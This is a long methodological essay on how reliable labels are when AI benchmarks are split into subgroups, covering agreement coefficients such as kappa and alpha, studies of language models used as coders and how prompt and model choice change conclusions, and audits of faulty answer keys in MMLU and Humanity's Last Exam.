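The formulas differ in how they treat Owen's greater readiness to call an item medical. Kappa includes that difference in its chance baseline, which lowers the baseline and raises the coefficient. Alpha counts it as disagreement. In this example, alpha's correction for small samples hides the effect. With thousands of items in the same proportions, kappa would still be 0.09 but alpha would be 0.05. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, consider kappa's treatment of the difference a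 serious flaw, because a systematic difference between coders is evidence of unreliable data. Artstein and Poesio agree that a pooled baseline is right for testing whether others could reproduce the labels, but note that the two approaches usually give similar results.

Alpha also works with any number of labellers, even if some skipped items, and it can count a near miss as less serious than a large disagreement. In Hayes and Krippendorff's example, five observers read 40 newspaper articles and rated how each portrayed a political candidate's chances, on a scale from sure loser to likely winner. Alpha was 0.48 when every disagreement counted equally and 0.76 when the calculation took the order of the ratings into account, because most disagreements were only one step apart. Difficulty labels such as "easy", "medium" and "hard" also have an order, but if an evaluation reports a separate score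 for "hard" questions, a "medium" question labelled "hard" counts towards the wrong score. The relevant alpha is then the one that counts every disagreement equally.

### How much agreement is enough

The most widely used thresholds come from Krippendorff's 1980 textbook, *Content Analysis*. He treated an alpha above 0.80 as good reliability and allowed tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.80. Carletta (1996), in *Assessing agreement on classification tasks*, urged language and dialogue researchers to adopt kappa from content analysis. Computational linguists adopted the thresholds along with kappa and have commonly used them since.

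Krippendorff chose 0.80 for a practical reason. *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (Reidsma and Carletta, 2008) reports that he had observed that correlations between two coded variables "tend to be insignificant" when reliability is lower. Noisy labels weaken a correlation for the same reason that they shrink a gap between slices. He added the condition that the disagreements must be random. Patterned disagreements can strengthen a correlation or create a false one, and he advised analysts to look for them.

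Krippendorff never meant the thresholds as a guarantee of quality. Artstein and Poesio describe his original wording about the lower threshold as "highly tentative and cautious", and quote a later edition in which he calls even 0.80 "a pretty low standard". Lombard and colleagues are slightly more lenient, regarding 0.90 as nearly always acceptable, 0.80 as acceptable in most situations and 0.70 as sometimes good enough for exploratory work.

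Medical researchers often use a much looser scale, which Landis and Koch proposed in 1977 without evidence for its cutoffs. On this scale, a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". The kappa value is more useful to a reader than the adjective, because an evaluator can truthfully report "substantial agreement" for labels with a kappa of 0.62, which would be too unreliable for even a tentative conclusion under Krippendorff's rule.

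A coefficient from a small sample is also uncertain. For the 40 newspaper articles, Hayes and Krippendorff estimated the uncertainty by recalculating alpha on thousands of random resamples of the data (bootstrapping). The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.71 to 0.81. The true alpha had about a 1% chance of being below 0.70 and a 95% chance of being below 0.80. They consider these probabilities much more useful than the usual test of whether agreement exceeds chance, because labels can pass that test and still be nearly worthless.

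### Rare slices and the dispute over kappa

The same percentage of agreement can produce very different kappas depending on how common the slice is. Suppose two labellers agree on 95% of items. If each puts half the items in the slice, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.90. If each puts 5% of the items in the slice, chance agreement is 0.05² + 0.95² = 90.5%, and kappa is (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.47.

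Some statisticians call it a paradox that kappa can be low for a rare category even when labellers agree on nearly every item, and they prefer coefficients that stay high in such cases. Prevalence-adjusted kappa fixes chance agreement at 50% for two categories, so it equals twice the observed agreement minus 1. Kilem Gwet's AC1 uses the same general formula as kappa but sets chance agreement at 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of items that the two labellers put in the slice. Gwet argues that labellers recognise most items and guess only on the difficult ones, so little of their agreement is luck when nearly every item is plainly outside the slice.

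The last column of this table adds two labellers who each put a random 5% of items in the slice without reading them:

| | Half in the slice | 5% in the slice | 5% at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both labellers include the item | 47.5% | 2.5% | 0.25% |
| Only one includes it | 5% | 5% | 9.5% |
| Neither includes it | 47.5% | 92.5% | 90.25% |
| Agreement | 95% | 95% | 90.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0 |
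| Prevalence-adjusted kappa | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| AC1 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

Both alternatives exceed 0.80 for labels that contain no information. An agreement check is meant to find out whether reading the items made a difference, so pointing out that real labellers do read them is not a good defence of AC1. Lombard and colleagues' own survey had the same weakness: they accepted a variable if its alpha was at least 0.70 or, failing that, if percentage agreement was at least 90%, and the random labellers would pass on the second criterion. Krippendorff replied in *Reliability in Content Analysis* (2004) that their discussion revealed many misconceptions about how these coefficients behave.

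Artstein and Poesio defend kappa's low values because they take reliability to mean the ability to tell categories apart. They show that for a rare category, kappa is close to the share of items one labeller puts in the category that the other puts there too. In the middle column that share is 2.5 out of 5, or 50%. This is also the right quantity for subgroup scores. If one of these labellers were perfect, the other would have a precision of only 50%, so half of the items in the slice would not belong there. The 92.5% of items that both labellers leave out provide almost no information about which items are in the slice.

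Kappa's critics are right that its values are hard to compare across datasets. A labeller with the same recall and specificity will get a lower kappa on a dataset where the slice is rarer, so a kappa of 0.47 on one dataset and 0.90 on another doesn't show that the labeller performed better on the second. Publishing the counts used to calculate kappa solves most of this problem, because readers can then calculate whichever measure they prefer.

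### Stability, reproducibility and accuracy

Krippendorff distinguishes three things that a check on labels can establish. Stability means that a labeller repeats its labels when it sees the same items again. Reproducibility, which he also calls replicability, means that different labellers independently assign the same labels from the same instructions. Accuracy means that the labels match a trusted standard. He ranks accuracy as the strongest evidence and stability as the weakest, but recommends reproducibility for most projects because a trusted standard rarely exists. People often confuse the three. For example, Craggs and Wood (2005) cite a coding manual for telephone conversations in which the stated purpose of kappa, a measure of agreement, is to "assess labelling accuracy".

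Running the same prompt twice on the same model tests only stability, which a consistently wrong labeller also has.

Comparing a model's labels with those of a second language model usually tests reproducibility, but only weakly, because the two models may have learned from much the same text and so make the same mistakes. In the first section's invented example of 2,000 questions, the labeller wrongly included 80 questions and missed 40. Suppose a second model makes the same number of errors of each kind. If the models' errors are independent, they agree on 89% of the questions and kappa is 0.41. If they share three quarters of their errors, they agree on 97% and kappa is 0.83. The labels would fail Krippendorff's threshold in the first case and meet it in the second, although both models have a precision of 60% in both cases. With shared errors, the models agree with each other better than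 either agrees with the reference labels, for which kappa is 0.63.

Adding a third model or taking a majority vote does not correct errors that all the models share. Artstein and Poesio warn that two human observers may also share a prejudice and both be wrong, and recommend using more than two coders to reduce that risk. Adding models from different developers may reduce it too, but how much depends on how different their errors are, and agreement between the models can't show that.

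A human check can test accuracy only if the human labels are good enough to serve as the standard. One person's labels show only how well the model agrees with that person. Two or more people need to label the same items independently, using a written definition that matches how the evaluation's readers will understand the slice. They also shouldn't see the model's label first. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) cites an experiment by Schroeder and colleagues in which a language model's suggestions changed how people labelled subjective material. Using labels influenced in this way as the standard can make a model look more accurate than it is.

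### Language models as coders

ContentBench is Haman's benchmark for language models that do content analysis. Its first dataset has 1,000 artificial social media posts about academic research, each in one of five categories such as praise, critique or sarcasm. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 proposed the reference labels, and Haman kept a post only if all three agreed, then checked the final labels personally. Of the 59 models tested, the best inexpensive ones agreed with these labels on about 97% to 99% of posts, and several could label 50,000 posts for a few dollars. Llama 3.2 3B, which is small enough to run on a personal computer, agreed with the labels on only 4% of the hardest sarcastic posts.

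With five categories, chance is unlikely to explain 97% agreement. The selection of posts matters more, because Haman required a unanimous verdict, which removed the ambiguous posts on which labellers are most likely to differ. Haman acknowledges that the results apply to clear cases, but an evaluator sorting real conversations has to label the ambiguous ones too. All three models could also share an error, so the only evidence that their unanimous labels are accurate is one person's audit.

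The results in Haman's review of earlier studies are more mixed. Language models have matched or beaten paid crowd workers, and sometimes experts, at labelling political messages. But Gielens and colleagues found that when GPT-4 Turbo sorted arguments from debates about social policy, its overall accuracy was high but its precision and recall varied greatly between types of argument. Ashwin and colleagues found that models' errors in coding interviews were related to characteristics of the people interviewed, which distorted the conclusions. Many of the models in these studies are several generations old, and newer ones probably make fewer errors, but the remaining errors could still be concentrated in particular slices.

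The procedure from content analysis also needs adjusting when the coders are software. Haman defines a software coder as a specific model version together with its prompt and sampling settings, because changes in wording or model can change the labels. Companies regularly update or withdraw their models, so an agreement figure for last year's version doesn't apply to this year's. Human coders also change over time, but a project can usually keep the same people throughout.

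### Equal kappas, unequal gaps

Krippendorff's thresholds are meant to protect conclusions, and for subgroup results the conclusion is often a gap. Take 1,000 questions, 100 of which truly belong to a slice. The tested model scores 60% on those and 80% on the rest, so the true gap is 20 points. Here are three labellers with the same kappa against the reference labels:

| Labeller | Kappa | Slice score | Score of the rest | Measured gap |
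|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses 30 members at random | 0.81 | 60% | 79.4% | 19.4 points |
| Finds every member but adds 41 intruders at random | 0.81 | 65.8% | 80% | 14.2 points |
| Misses 30 members, mostly ones the model gets wrong | 0.81 | 72.9% | 78.4% | 5.5 points |

All three labellers pass the 0.80 threshold, but the gap measured with their labels ranges from nearly correct to about a quarter of its true size. The first two differ because false alarms distort the gap more than misses do when a slice is small. Kappa combines both kinds of error into one number, so it can't show which kind a labeller makes. Reporting precision and recall would distinguish the first two labellers.

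It would not separate the first labeller from the third, because the two have the same counts in every cell of the two-by-two table and therefore the same precision and recall. The third labeller misses hard questions. The tested model answers 30% of the missed questions correctly, compared with 73% of the questions in the slice. An evaluator can notice this only by comparing the model's scores on correctly and incorrectly labelled items, which requires the outcomes as well as the labels.

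Reidsma and Carletta demonstrated the same problem for classifiers trained on human labels. They created 3,000 artificial items with known true labels, added errors to simulate human coders, and trained a neural network on 2,000 of the items. They tested it on the other 1,000, once against the simulated coders' labels and once against the true ones. When the errors were random, the network learned to ignore them and scored higher against the true labels than against the coders' labels, even at low kappas. When the simulated coders overused one category, the network learned to overuse it too, so its score against their labels overstated its performance. If the real pattern in the data was weak, this could happen even with a kappa above 0.80.

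A low agreement coefficient is more informative than a high one. If independent people following the codebook can't agree on which items are medical, it is unclear which items belong in the slice, and no conclusion should rest on its score. High agreement among these people shows that the definition is usable, and high agreement between them and the automated labeller shows that most items are in the right slice. Neither result limits the error in a score gap between slices, because that error depends on how the model scores on the mislabelled items.

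## Experiments that change the labeller and keep the data

An evaluator can test whether a result depends on the labeller by relabelling the same items with a different model, prompt or rule and recalculating the result. Social scientists now use language models to sort speeches, tweets and news reports into categories before comparing groups, so they have run this test on a large scale. McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026) note that most evaluations of such labellers test a single model or configuration and therefore can't show how much that choice matters.

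### How often the conclusion changes

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) relabelled the texts from 37 tasks in 21 social-science datasets. The tasks included spotting hate speech and deciding whether a sentence in a British party manifesto was economically left-wing or right-wing. It used 18 models, from Llama 3.2 1B up to GPT-4o, with at least five plausible prompts per task, and collected 13 million labels.

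They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two groups of texts. One was that Conservative manifestos contain a larger share of right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. The groups came from recorded facts, such as the party, or from a keyword in the text, so they stayed the same whichever labeller was used. For each hypothesis, they ran the comparison with human labels and again with each model's labels, and checked whether both gave the same answer at the usual 5% significance level.

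Taking the human-labelled result as the truth, they counted four types of error. A Type I error is a significant difference that the human labels don't show, and a Type II error is a missed difference. Type S (for "sign") means a significant difference in the wrong direction. Type M (for "magnitude") means the right direction but the wrong size. These are the rates for the first three:

| Source of labels | False difference (Type I) | Missed difference (Type II) | Reversed difference (Type S) | Overall risk |
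|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The overall risk is half the sum of the other three columns. This gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference, so the overall risk differs slightly from the share of all hypotheses that came out wrong.

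Random labels seldom produced a false difference, because they were unrelated to the groups. GPT-4o's labels produced one about three times as often. Some of those comparisons were probably so close to significance that a few different labels changed the result. But Baumann and colleagues also simulated labellers that made purely random errors at the same F1 score as the real models, and on several tasks the real models led to more wrong conclusions. This suggests that the models made differential errors, mislabelling one group's texts more than the other's.

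In the Llama family, moving from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters cut the risk of a wrong conclusion by 14 percentage points, and moving from 8 billion to 70 billion cut it by only 5 more. The risk also varied widely by task, from as low as 5% for detecting humour to above 65% for some models on ideology, factuality and the framing of an issue. Labels with high F1 scores still led to wrong conclusions, 16% of the time on one task with an F1 of 96% and half the time on another with an F1 of 93%.

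Conclusions about large differences were more reliable than conclusions about small ones. When the human labels gave a p-value just above 0.05, the rate of false differences approached 70%. This is partly because a p-value that moves from 0.06 to 0.04 counts as a wrong conclusion even though the estimate has barely changed. But errors were still common far from the cut-off, and the size estimates were poor even when the conclusion was right. GPT-4o's estimates of correctly detected differences were off by about 40% on average, and only 2.7% of them came within 10% of the true size.

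It was hard to predict which results would fail. A regression on the task, the model, its F1 score, the prompt style and the distance from the significance threshold explained only 15% of the variation in errors. Agreement among the human labellers didn't predict the risk either, but this was a weak test because the researchers had already discarded texts on which people disagreed, so agreement was perfect on many of the tasks.

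The "hacking" in the title means choosing a configuration because of the result it gives. For 94.4% of hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. Where there was a real difference, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases and at least one reversed it in 68.3%. Using only the seven best models lowered the 94.4% and 98.1% figures to about 70%.

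These figures partly reflect the number of attempts. Eighteen models with five prompts each make 90 combinations, and 90 independent tests with a 5% false-positive rate would yield at least one false positive 99% of the time. The real attempts weren't independent, but the arithmetic shows why "at least one" is an easy criterion to meet with so many attempts. An evaluator who tries several category prompts and keeps the one that gives the most sensible-looking table is also choosing among results, even without meaning to cheat, and readers will see only the table that was kept.

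### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

Two models can have the same accuracy but get different questions right, so a good accuracy score may not be enough to choose a labeller. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) tested whether models with similar scores are interchangeable. On MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions, pairs of models with accuracy above 60% gave different answers to between 16% and 38% of the questions.

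They then simulated how this affects a regression. In their example, a researcher uses a language model to find which of 10,000 patient records mention a bad reaction, to learn whether a new antibiotic causes more reactions than an older drug. The true coefficient is 1.0.

| Simulated labeller | Accuracy | Estimated coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Makes errors at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of reactions to the new drug, 1% to the old | 93.6% | 0.37 |
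| Misses 3% of reactions to the new drug, 30% to the old | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate labeller gives the most accurate estimate of the new drug's safety. The other two are almost equally accurate, but one makes the drug look much safer than it is and the other makes it look more dangerous.

A similar problem appeared in real data. Yang and Wang had eight language models rescore children's essays from a trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 young pupils. The original scores, given by trained people, produced an effect size of 0.44. All eight models' scores also showed a benefit, but the estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. GPT-oss-120B's scores correlated best with the human ones but gave a fairly modest estimate, while the estimate closest to the original came from Gemma 3 27B, whose scores had a lower correlation.

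Gemma did much worse on a study of Russian state television. The study had originally found that reports were more likely to connect Russian officials with good economic news than with bad. Some models reproduced this result, but Gemma and one other model produced the opposite. The original labels came from crowd workers and may also contain many errors, so these two models aren't necessarily wrong. Still, a researcher using only one model would not have known that the direction was in doubt, and Gemma's good result on the essays would have been falsely reassuring.

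Two studies are a small basis for a general claim, but *Benchmark Illusion* has some wider support. *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) summarises a re-analysis by Yang and colleagues of 14 published studies, in which Krippendorff's alpha between pairs of models ranged from 0.16 to 0.69. Even the best pair barely reached the level at which Krippendorff allows tentative conclusions. Changing the model often shifted the estimated effects and sometimes changed whether they were statistically significant.

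### Wording, roles and famous names

Changing the prompt can also change the labels, even when the model stays the same. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, asked LLMs which of two business model descriptions was better in some respect. They ran each version of the prompt 20 times on the same pair and measured the change in the probability of choosing the same description.

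| Change in the prompt | Shift, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Asking which is the better idea instead of which is likelier to succeed | 0.3 |
| Asking which is better written instead of which is likelier to succeed | 12.7 |
| Answering as a founder instead of as an investor | 15.8 |
| Answering as an environmental activist instead of as an investor | 69.4 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 3.2 |
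| Rearranging the clauses, compared with other phrasings | 8.4 to 28.1 |
| Naming Elon Musk as a backer instead of an unknown person | 13.2 |

The 0.3-point and 3.2-point shifts could easily be chance. Some of the other shifts are legitimate, since good writing is a different criterion from likely success. The shifts caused by changing the role are harder to justify, because the question was still which business was more likely to succeed. Rearranging clauses shouldn't matter. Musk's name, which worked about as well as Peter Thiel's, shouldn't matter either to someone judging the business itself. (The unknown person was one of the researchers.) A model that sorts exam questions by difficulty could make the same kind of mistake if it reads that a question comes from an olympiad.

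The answer format also mattered. When GPT-4o-mini was asked whether the first business was better, its answers were nearly always no in a yes-or-no format, but tended towards yes on a five-point scale or when given as a probability. An evaluator who defines a slice with a yes-or-no question could therefore get a very different set of items from one who applies a cut-off to a score.

All these figures come from a single pair of descriptions. Repeating the prompt 20 times shows that a shift is real for that pair, but it doesn't show how much the labels of a thousand varied texts would change. If the model rates the two businesses nearly equally, small changes will have large effects.

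The same limitation undermines the study's most striking number, an average kappa of 0.026 between six models. Kappa measures whether two labellers make the same distinctions between items, but the study had only one item. Camuffo and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that kappa is strictly meant for distinct items. The raw choices are more informative. Gemini 2.0 Flash picked the first business every time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked it 15% of the time.

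*What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) also finds that prompts with the same meaning can produce significantly different labels, especially on tasks that call for interpretation. A majority vote across prompts made the labels more stable but didn't remove the problem. These findings are compatible with the tiny role of prompt style in Baumann and colleagues' regression, because a rewording that helps on one task and hurts on another would have little average effect but could still overturn a particular result.

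### When the item is the problem

Some of this instability may come from the texts. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) make this case in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, using newer models that include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. They took one yes-or-no labelling task from each of 14 political science papers and drew 100 texts for each task. All three labelled every text independently, and 13 models did the same from identical instructions.

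On the seven tasks where the three people agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61. Every model except the oldest, Mistral 7B, had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. On the other seven tasks, the people's alpha fell to 0.28, and the same 12 models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. The texts that were hard for people were also hard for the models. On average, the models matched the third person on more than 80% of texts where the other two agreed, compared with only about 65% where they disagreed.

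Clearer instructions reduced the disagreement. For a task about whether a text discusses an adversary's domestic politics, the researchers added sharper definitions and rules for mixed cases. Alpha among the researchers themselves rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached nearly the same level. Two small models got worse, perhaps because they couldn't handle the longer instructions.

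Nakamura and colleagues conclude that a human label shouldn't automatically be preferred when a model disagrees with it. That is fair for labels like theirs, but those labels are a low standard for a model to meet. They deliberately skipped the training and pilot rounds that content analysts recommend, and agreement among their labellers exceeded an alpha of 0.667 on only three of the 14 tasks. A model that agrees with such labellers as well as they agree with each other may still be too unreliable to define a subgroup.

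Ambiguity also can't explain all the wrong conclusions in Baumann and colleagues' study, because they had removed the texts their human labellers disagreed on. The strongest model they used dates from 2024, so today's models would probably do better. It is unclear how much better, because Nakamura and colleagues' main tests measured agreement on labels, not the effect on group comparisons.

Evaluators who distrust human labels could use a check that doesn't require them. Hansen (2026), in the Federal Reserve staff paper *Validating Large Language Model Annotations*, has a model label a passage and then write new passages to fit that label. The label fails the check if the original is much less similar to the new passages than they are to one another. The model must first show that it can recover the right label from its own passages, and that the passages it writes for different labels are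 distinguishable.

In trials on five financial texts with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, sorting by positive, neutral or negative sentiment passed the check every time. A five-level scale failed on two of the texts. The model labelled both "mostly negative", but gave that label to only 7% and 5% of the "mostly negative" passages it wrote itself. Labels of "clear" or "vague" failed on three texts, even with both words defined. On a larger set of news sentences, 82% of the labels passed the check where human annotators had been unanimous and 68% where they had been divided. The model's labels matched the human ones 92% and 65% of the time in those two groups.

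The check is good at exposing categories that a model can't keep apart, such as "mostly negative" and "negative". It is less suited to detecting when a model has the wrong concept of a category. A model that files questions about sick dogs under medicine could also write veterinary passages when asked for medical ones, and the label would pass. Hansen points out another limitation that matters for safety evaluations. A model may recognise hate speech but refuse to write it, and then the check can't be run.

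### Keywords against a language model

Keyword rules are perfectly repeatable but can be badly wrong, so none of this is a reason to go back to them. In *SkillSelect-Serve*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) needed risk ratings for 35,353 "skills", which are reusable packages of instructions an AI agent can load for a task. They had a frontier model rate a sample of 120 on a four-level scale and compared cheaper methods with it. Keyword rules gave the same rating as the model for only 34.2% of the sample. The rules rated far too many skills as high-risk, because harmless words such as "token" matched patterns meant to catch security problems.

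A cheaper language model gave the same rating as the frontier model for 71.7% of the sample. The paper's main text compares the keywords' 34.2% with a higher figure for the cheaper model, 95.8%, but that figure also counts ratings one level off.

Two graduate students then rated 120 skills without seeing any model's answers. They agreed on 95%, so the scale was clear enough for people to apply consistently. The cheaper model matched their consensus on 70.8% and the frontier model matched it on 66.7%, so the model used as the reference was no better than the one under test.

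The most worrying result is that the cheaper model rated as medium all six skills that the students had rated as high-risk, the rarest level. Zheng and colleagues describe these as near misses because every rating was only one level off, but for anyone reporting results on a "high-risk" slice, recall is zero out of six. Six cases are too few for a good estimate, but they show how a labeller can seem accurate overall and still miss every high-risk case.

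### Errors added on purpose

Researchers can also corrupt correct labels to measure the effect. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, did this with classifiers for handwritten digits, chest X-rays, faces and online comments. The training data contained misleading patterns, and they tried methods that use subgroup labels to stop a classifier from learning those patterns. They corrupted between 1% and 50% of the subgroup labels.

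Two of the methods give some subgroups more weight in training. Their results got worse once more than 10% of the labels were wrong, but the classifiers still beat one trained without any correction. Average accuracy on the worse-off group was 78% with correct labels, 74% with half the labels wrong, and 71% with no correction.

Alloula and colleagues put errors only into the training labels and measured accuracy with the correct subgroups, so their result is not evidence that subgroup scores tolerate bad labels. Reweighting can still work with noisy labels as long as the mislabelled groups differ enough in composition. But label errors shrink a measured gap, and by the earlier shrinkage formula the gap disappears when half the labels of two equally sized groups are wrong at random.

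### From regressions to benchmark slices

In their social-science experiments, Baumann and colleagues fixed the groups and had models label the outcome. When an AI benchmark is split into subgroups, the labels instead define the groups, and the outcome is the tested model's score.

When there are two groups and each answer is right or wrong, statistical significance does not depend on whether the label defines the groups or is the outcome. The data form a two-by-two table, and the odds ratio, which the paper's regressions estimate, is the same either way. The paper's finding that label errors can create or hide a significant difference therefore applies in principle to slices.

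Labelling errors can shrink a measured gap much more when they affect the groups than when they affect the outcome. If the errors are nondifferential, errors in outcome labels multiply the gap by recall + specificity − 1, and errors in group labels multiply it by PPV + NPV − 1, as in the earlier shrinkage formula. With recall and specificity both at 95%, the first factor is 0.90 however rare the category is, but the second is 0.28 for a slice that makes up 2% of the items. An error rate that does little harm in a study of manifestos could therefore badly distort a comparison involving a rare type of harmful request.

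Other differences favour the benchmarks. Evaluators mostly report scores and rankings without a significance test, so a 31% risk of a wrong conclusion doesn't mean that 31% of published slice results are wrong. Many subject labels are also easier to assign than political ideology or the framing of a news story, though "harmful" and "suspects a test" are closer to those interpretive categories and are likely to be less stable. When several models answer the same labelled questions, they share the same labelling errors, which gives rankings some protection that a comparison between two political parties doesn't have.

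That protection weakens if the labeller's mistakes fall on questions that are unusually hard for one tested model. This could happen when the two models come from the same family and make mistakes on the same wording. An easy test would be to relabel the slice with a model from another developer. If the ranking changes, at least one set of labels is unfit for the comparison. The ranking could also stay the same because both labellers make the same errors.

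## Errors in the answer keys, subjects and skill labels of capability benchmarks

Subject scores can mislead even when every question has the right subject label, because some subjects have far worse answer keys than others. Most of the evidence on this comes from capability benchmarks, which test what a model knows or can do. Evaluators also use language models to add finer labels to these benchmarks for the skills each question requires, and those labels have problems too.

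### Faulty questions in MMLU

MMLU, for several years a standard test of language models' general knowledge, has 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Students collected the questions from free online sources. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 random questions from each subject. The experts judged whether the question and its options were clear, then whether exactly one option was correct, and finally whether the answer key marked that option. They traced questions to their original sources where they could. Gema and colleagues weighted the results by subject size and estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions were faulty.

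That average hides large differences. These are some of the worst subjects:

| Subject | Faulty, out of 100 | Wrong key | Several correct answers | Unclear question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 57 | 33 | 4 | 14 |
| Logical fallacies | 26 | 3 | 3 | 14 |
| College chemistry | 25 | 21 | 0 | 2 |
| Professional law | 18 | 2 | 11 | 4 |
| Business ethics | 14 | 0 | 0 | 14 |

The remaining faults are unclear options and questions with no correct answer. The experts found three or fewer faulty questions in 32 of the 57 subjects, including nine where they found none. Virology, logical fallacies and college chemistry account for almost a third of the faulty questions in the sample.

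The errors cluster by subject because each subject's questions came from a few sources of its own. Many of the virology questions with wrong keys are easy, such as one on the description of a pandemic, so the mistakes probably arose when someone copied the questions from a textbook's website. In college chemistry, some multi-line questions lost their last option, and part of the question became option A.

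The experts' own labels are also uncertain. Three annotators compared their judgements in five of the worst subjects, and their agreement on whether a question was faulty (Cohen's kappa) was 0.95 in college chemistry but only 0.67 in virology. A different group of experts might therefore have reached a noticeably different figure for virology.

A few subjects also have misleading names. Gema and colleagues point out that "professional law" and "professional accounting" assume American rules, often without stating this in the question. Even if every answer key were correct, a British law firm could mistake the law score for a measure of how well a model knows British law.

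The effect on rankings is less clear than the effect on scores. Ten leading models of the time scored between 55% and 60% on the full virology section as published, and between 86% and 93% on the 43 sound questions in the sample. Among these ten, Llama 3.1 405B rose from eighth to a tie for first, while an older version of GPT-4 fell from a tie for third to last. The paper describes Llama's move as 16th to first, but 16th was its place on a much longer leaderboard. With only 43 questions, the difference between first and last is three answers, so the new order is hardly more trustworthy than the old one.

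Some of the published ranking changes can't be right. GPT-4's score in human sexuality reportedly fell from 91% to 43% when the faulty questions were removed, but only 17 of the 100 sampled questions were faulty, far too few to cause such a drop. In college chemistry, GPT-4 Turbo scored 53% on all 100 questions and 76% on the 75 sound ones, which would mean it answered 53 questions correctly in total but 57 of the sound ones. The two sets of scores must come from different runs, and differences between runs could account for other changes in rank too.

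### How bad keys create a gap

Suppose a model is equally good at two subjects and answers 90% of sound four-option questions correctly in both. In one subject 50% of the questions are faulty, and in the other 3% are. Its score in each is a mixture, like that of a slice with intruders:

observed score = (1 − faulty share) × score on sound questions + faulty share × rate of matching the key on faulty questions

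The false gap is therefore the difference between the two faulty shares, here 47 points, multiplied by how much better the model does on sound questions than on faulty ones. Its size depends on what is wrong with the questions:

| What happens on the faulty questions | Matches the key | Subject with 50% faulty | Subject with 3% faulty | False gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The key is wrong and the model answers as usual | 3.3% | 46.7% | 87.4% | 40.7 points |
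| The question makes no sense and the model guesses | 25% | 57.5% | 88.1% | 30.6 points |
| The model has memorised the published key | 100% | 95.0% | 90.3% | −4.7 points |

In the first row, the model matches a wrong key only when it happens to choose the same wrong option. In the last row, the model appears stronger in the subject with the worse key.

Virology seems to fall between the last two rows. A model that scores 91% on the sound questions and 60% overall must have matched the key on roughly a third of the faulty ones. In professional law and formal logic, some models scored at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones, and Gema and colleagues suggest that the models may have memorised the questions in training. Most of the faulty questions in those two subjects have several correct answers, so a simpler possibility is that a capable model will often pick the one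 in the key.

Wrong keys also make differences between models look smaller. If all the faulty questions have wrong keys, a model that would score 90% with correct keys scores 46.7% in virology, the worse subject, and one that would score 80% scores 43.3%. The 10-point lead shrinks to 3.3 points, compared with 9.6 in the cleaner subject. An evaluator could easily conclude that the models are about equally good at virology, even though they differ clearly in other subjects.

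### Audits of newer benchmarks

Answer keys are harder to check when the questions are harder. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of the same name (HLE) to test the strongest models, with 2,500 questions across dozens of subjects. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research agents, used human review and AI analysis to check the chemistry and biology answers against published literature. It found that about 29% were incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. When the benchmark was built, experts spent only a few minutes on each question, and the rules didn't require a full accuracy check. Scale AI, one of the organisations behind HLE, later did its own check and put the error rate at 18%.

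HLE's organisers also screened out questions that leading models could answer. This makes a benchmark harder, but it increases the share of questions with wrong keys, because a model's correct answer to such a question is marked wrong and the question stays in.

*HLE-Verified* reviewed the whole benchmark. Its reviewers passed 668 questions as written, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions may concern only the worked solution, so the number of wrong answers may be lower than 1,143. Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the verified version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose original wording or answer was wrong. Part of that rise may come from the review method, because the reviewers used frontier models' answers to help find suspicious keys. They were therefore more likely to notice a wrong key that differed from the models' answers than one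 that matched them.

For the revised benchmark, reviewers repaired questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where experts can settle the right answer, but mostly moved doubtful questions in more subjective fields to the uncertain set. A comparison of science with the humanities on the verified version would therefore set a group that includes many repaired questions against one made up mainly of questions that passed the first check.

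In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) looked for wrong answer keys without using experts. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates each test-taker's ability and how the chance of a correct answer to each question changes with ability. Stronger models match the key more often on sound questions but less often on questions with wrong keys. Land and Bikel fitted two curves to the answers for each question, one in which a very strong model always matches the key and one in which it never does. They ranked the questions by how much better the second curve fitted.

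The analysis covered 114 models and nearly 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks. Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% had wrong keys. The second curve fitted better for 874 questions, and 81% of these had a wrong key or no single defensible answer, compared with 3% of the others. Some mistakes arose because later benchmarks had copied questions and their errors from older ones, including GSM8K (school mathematics) and MMLU-Pro (a harder successor to MMLU). Others came from mechanical rules. For example, one benchmark pairs a deliberately short correct answer with a detailed answer containing an inserted error, but the short answer is sometimes worse.

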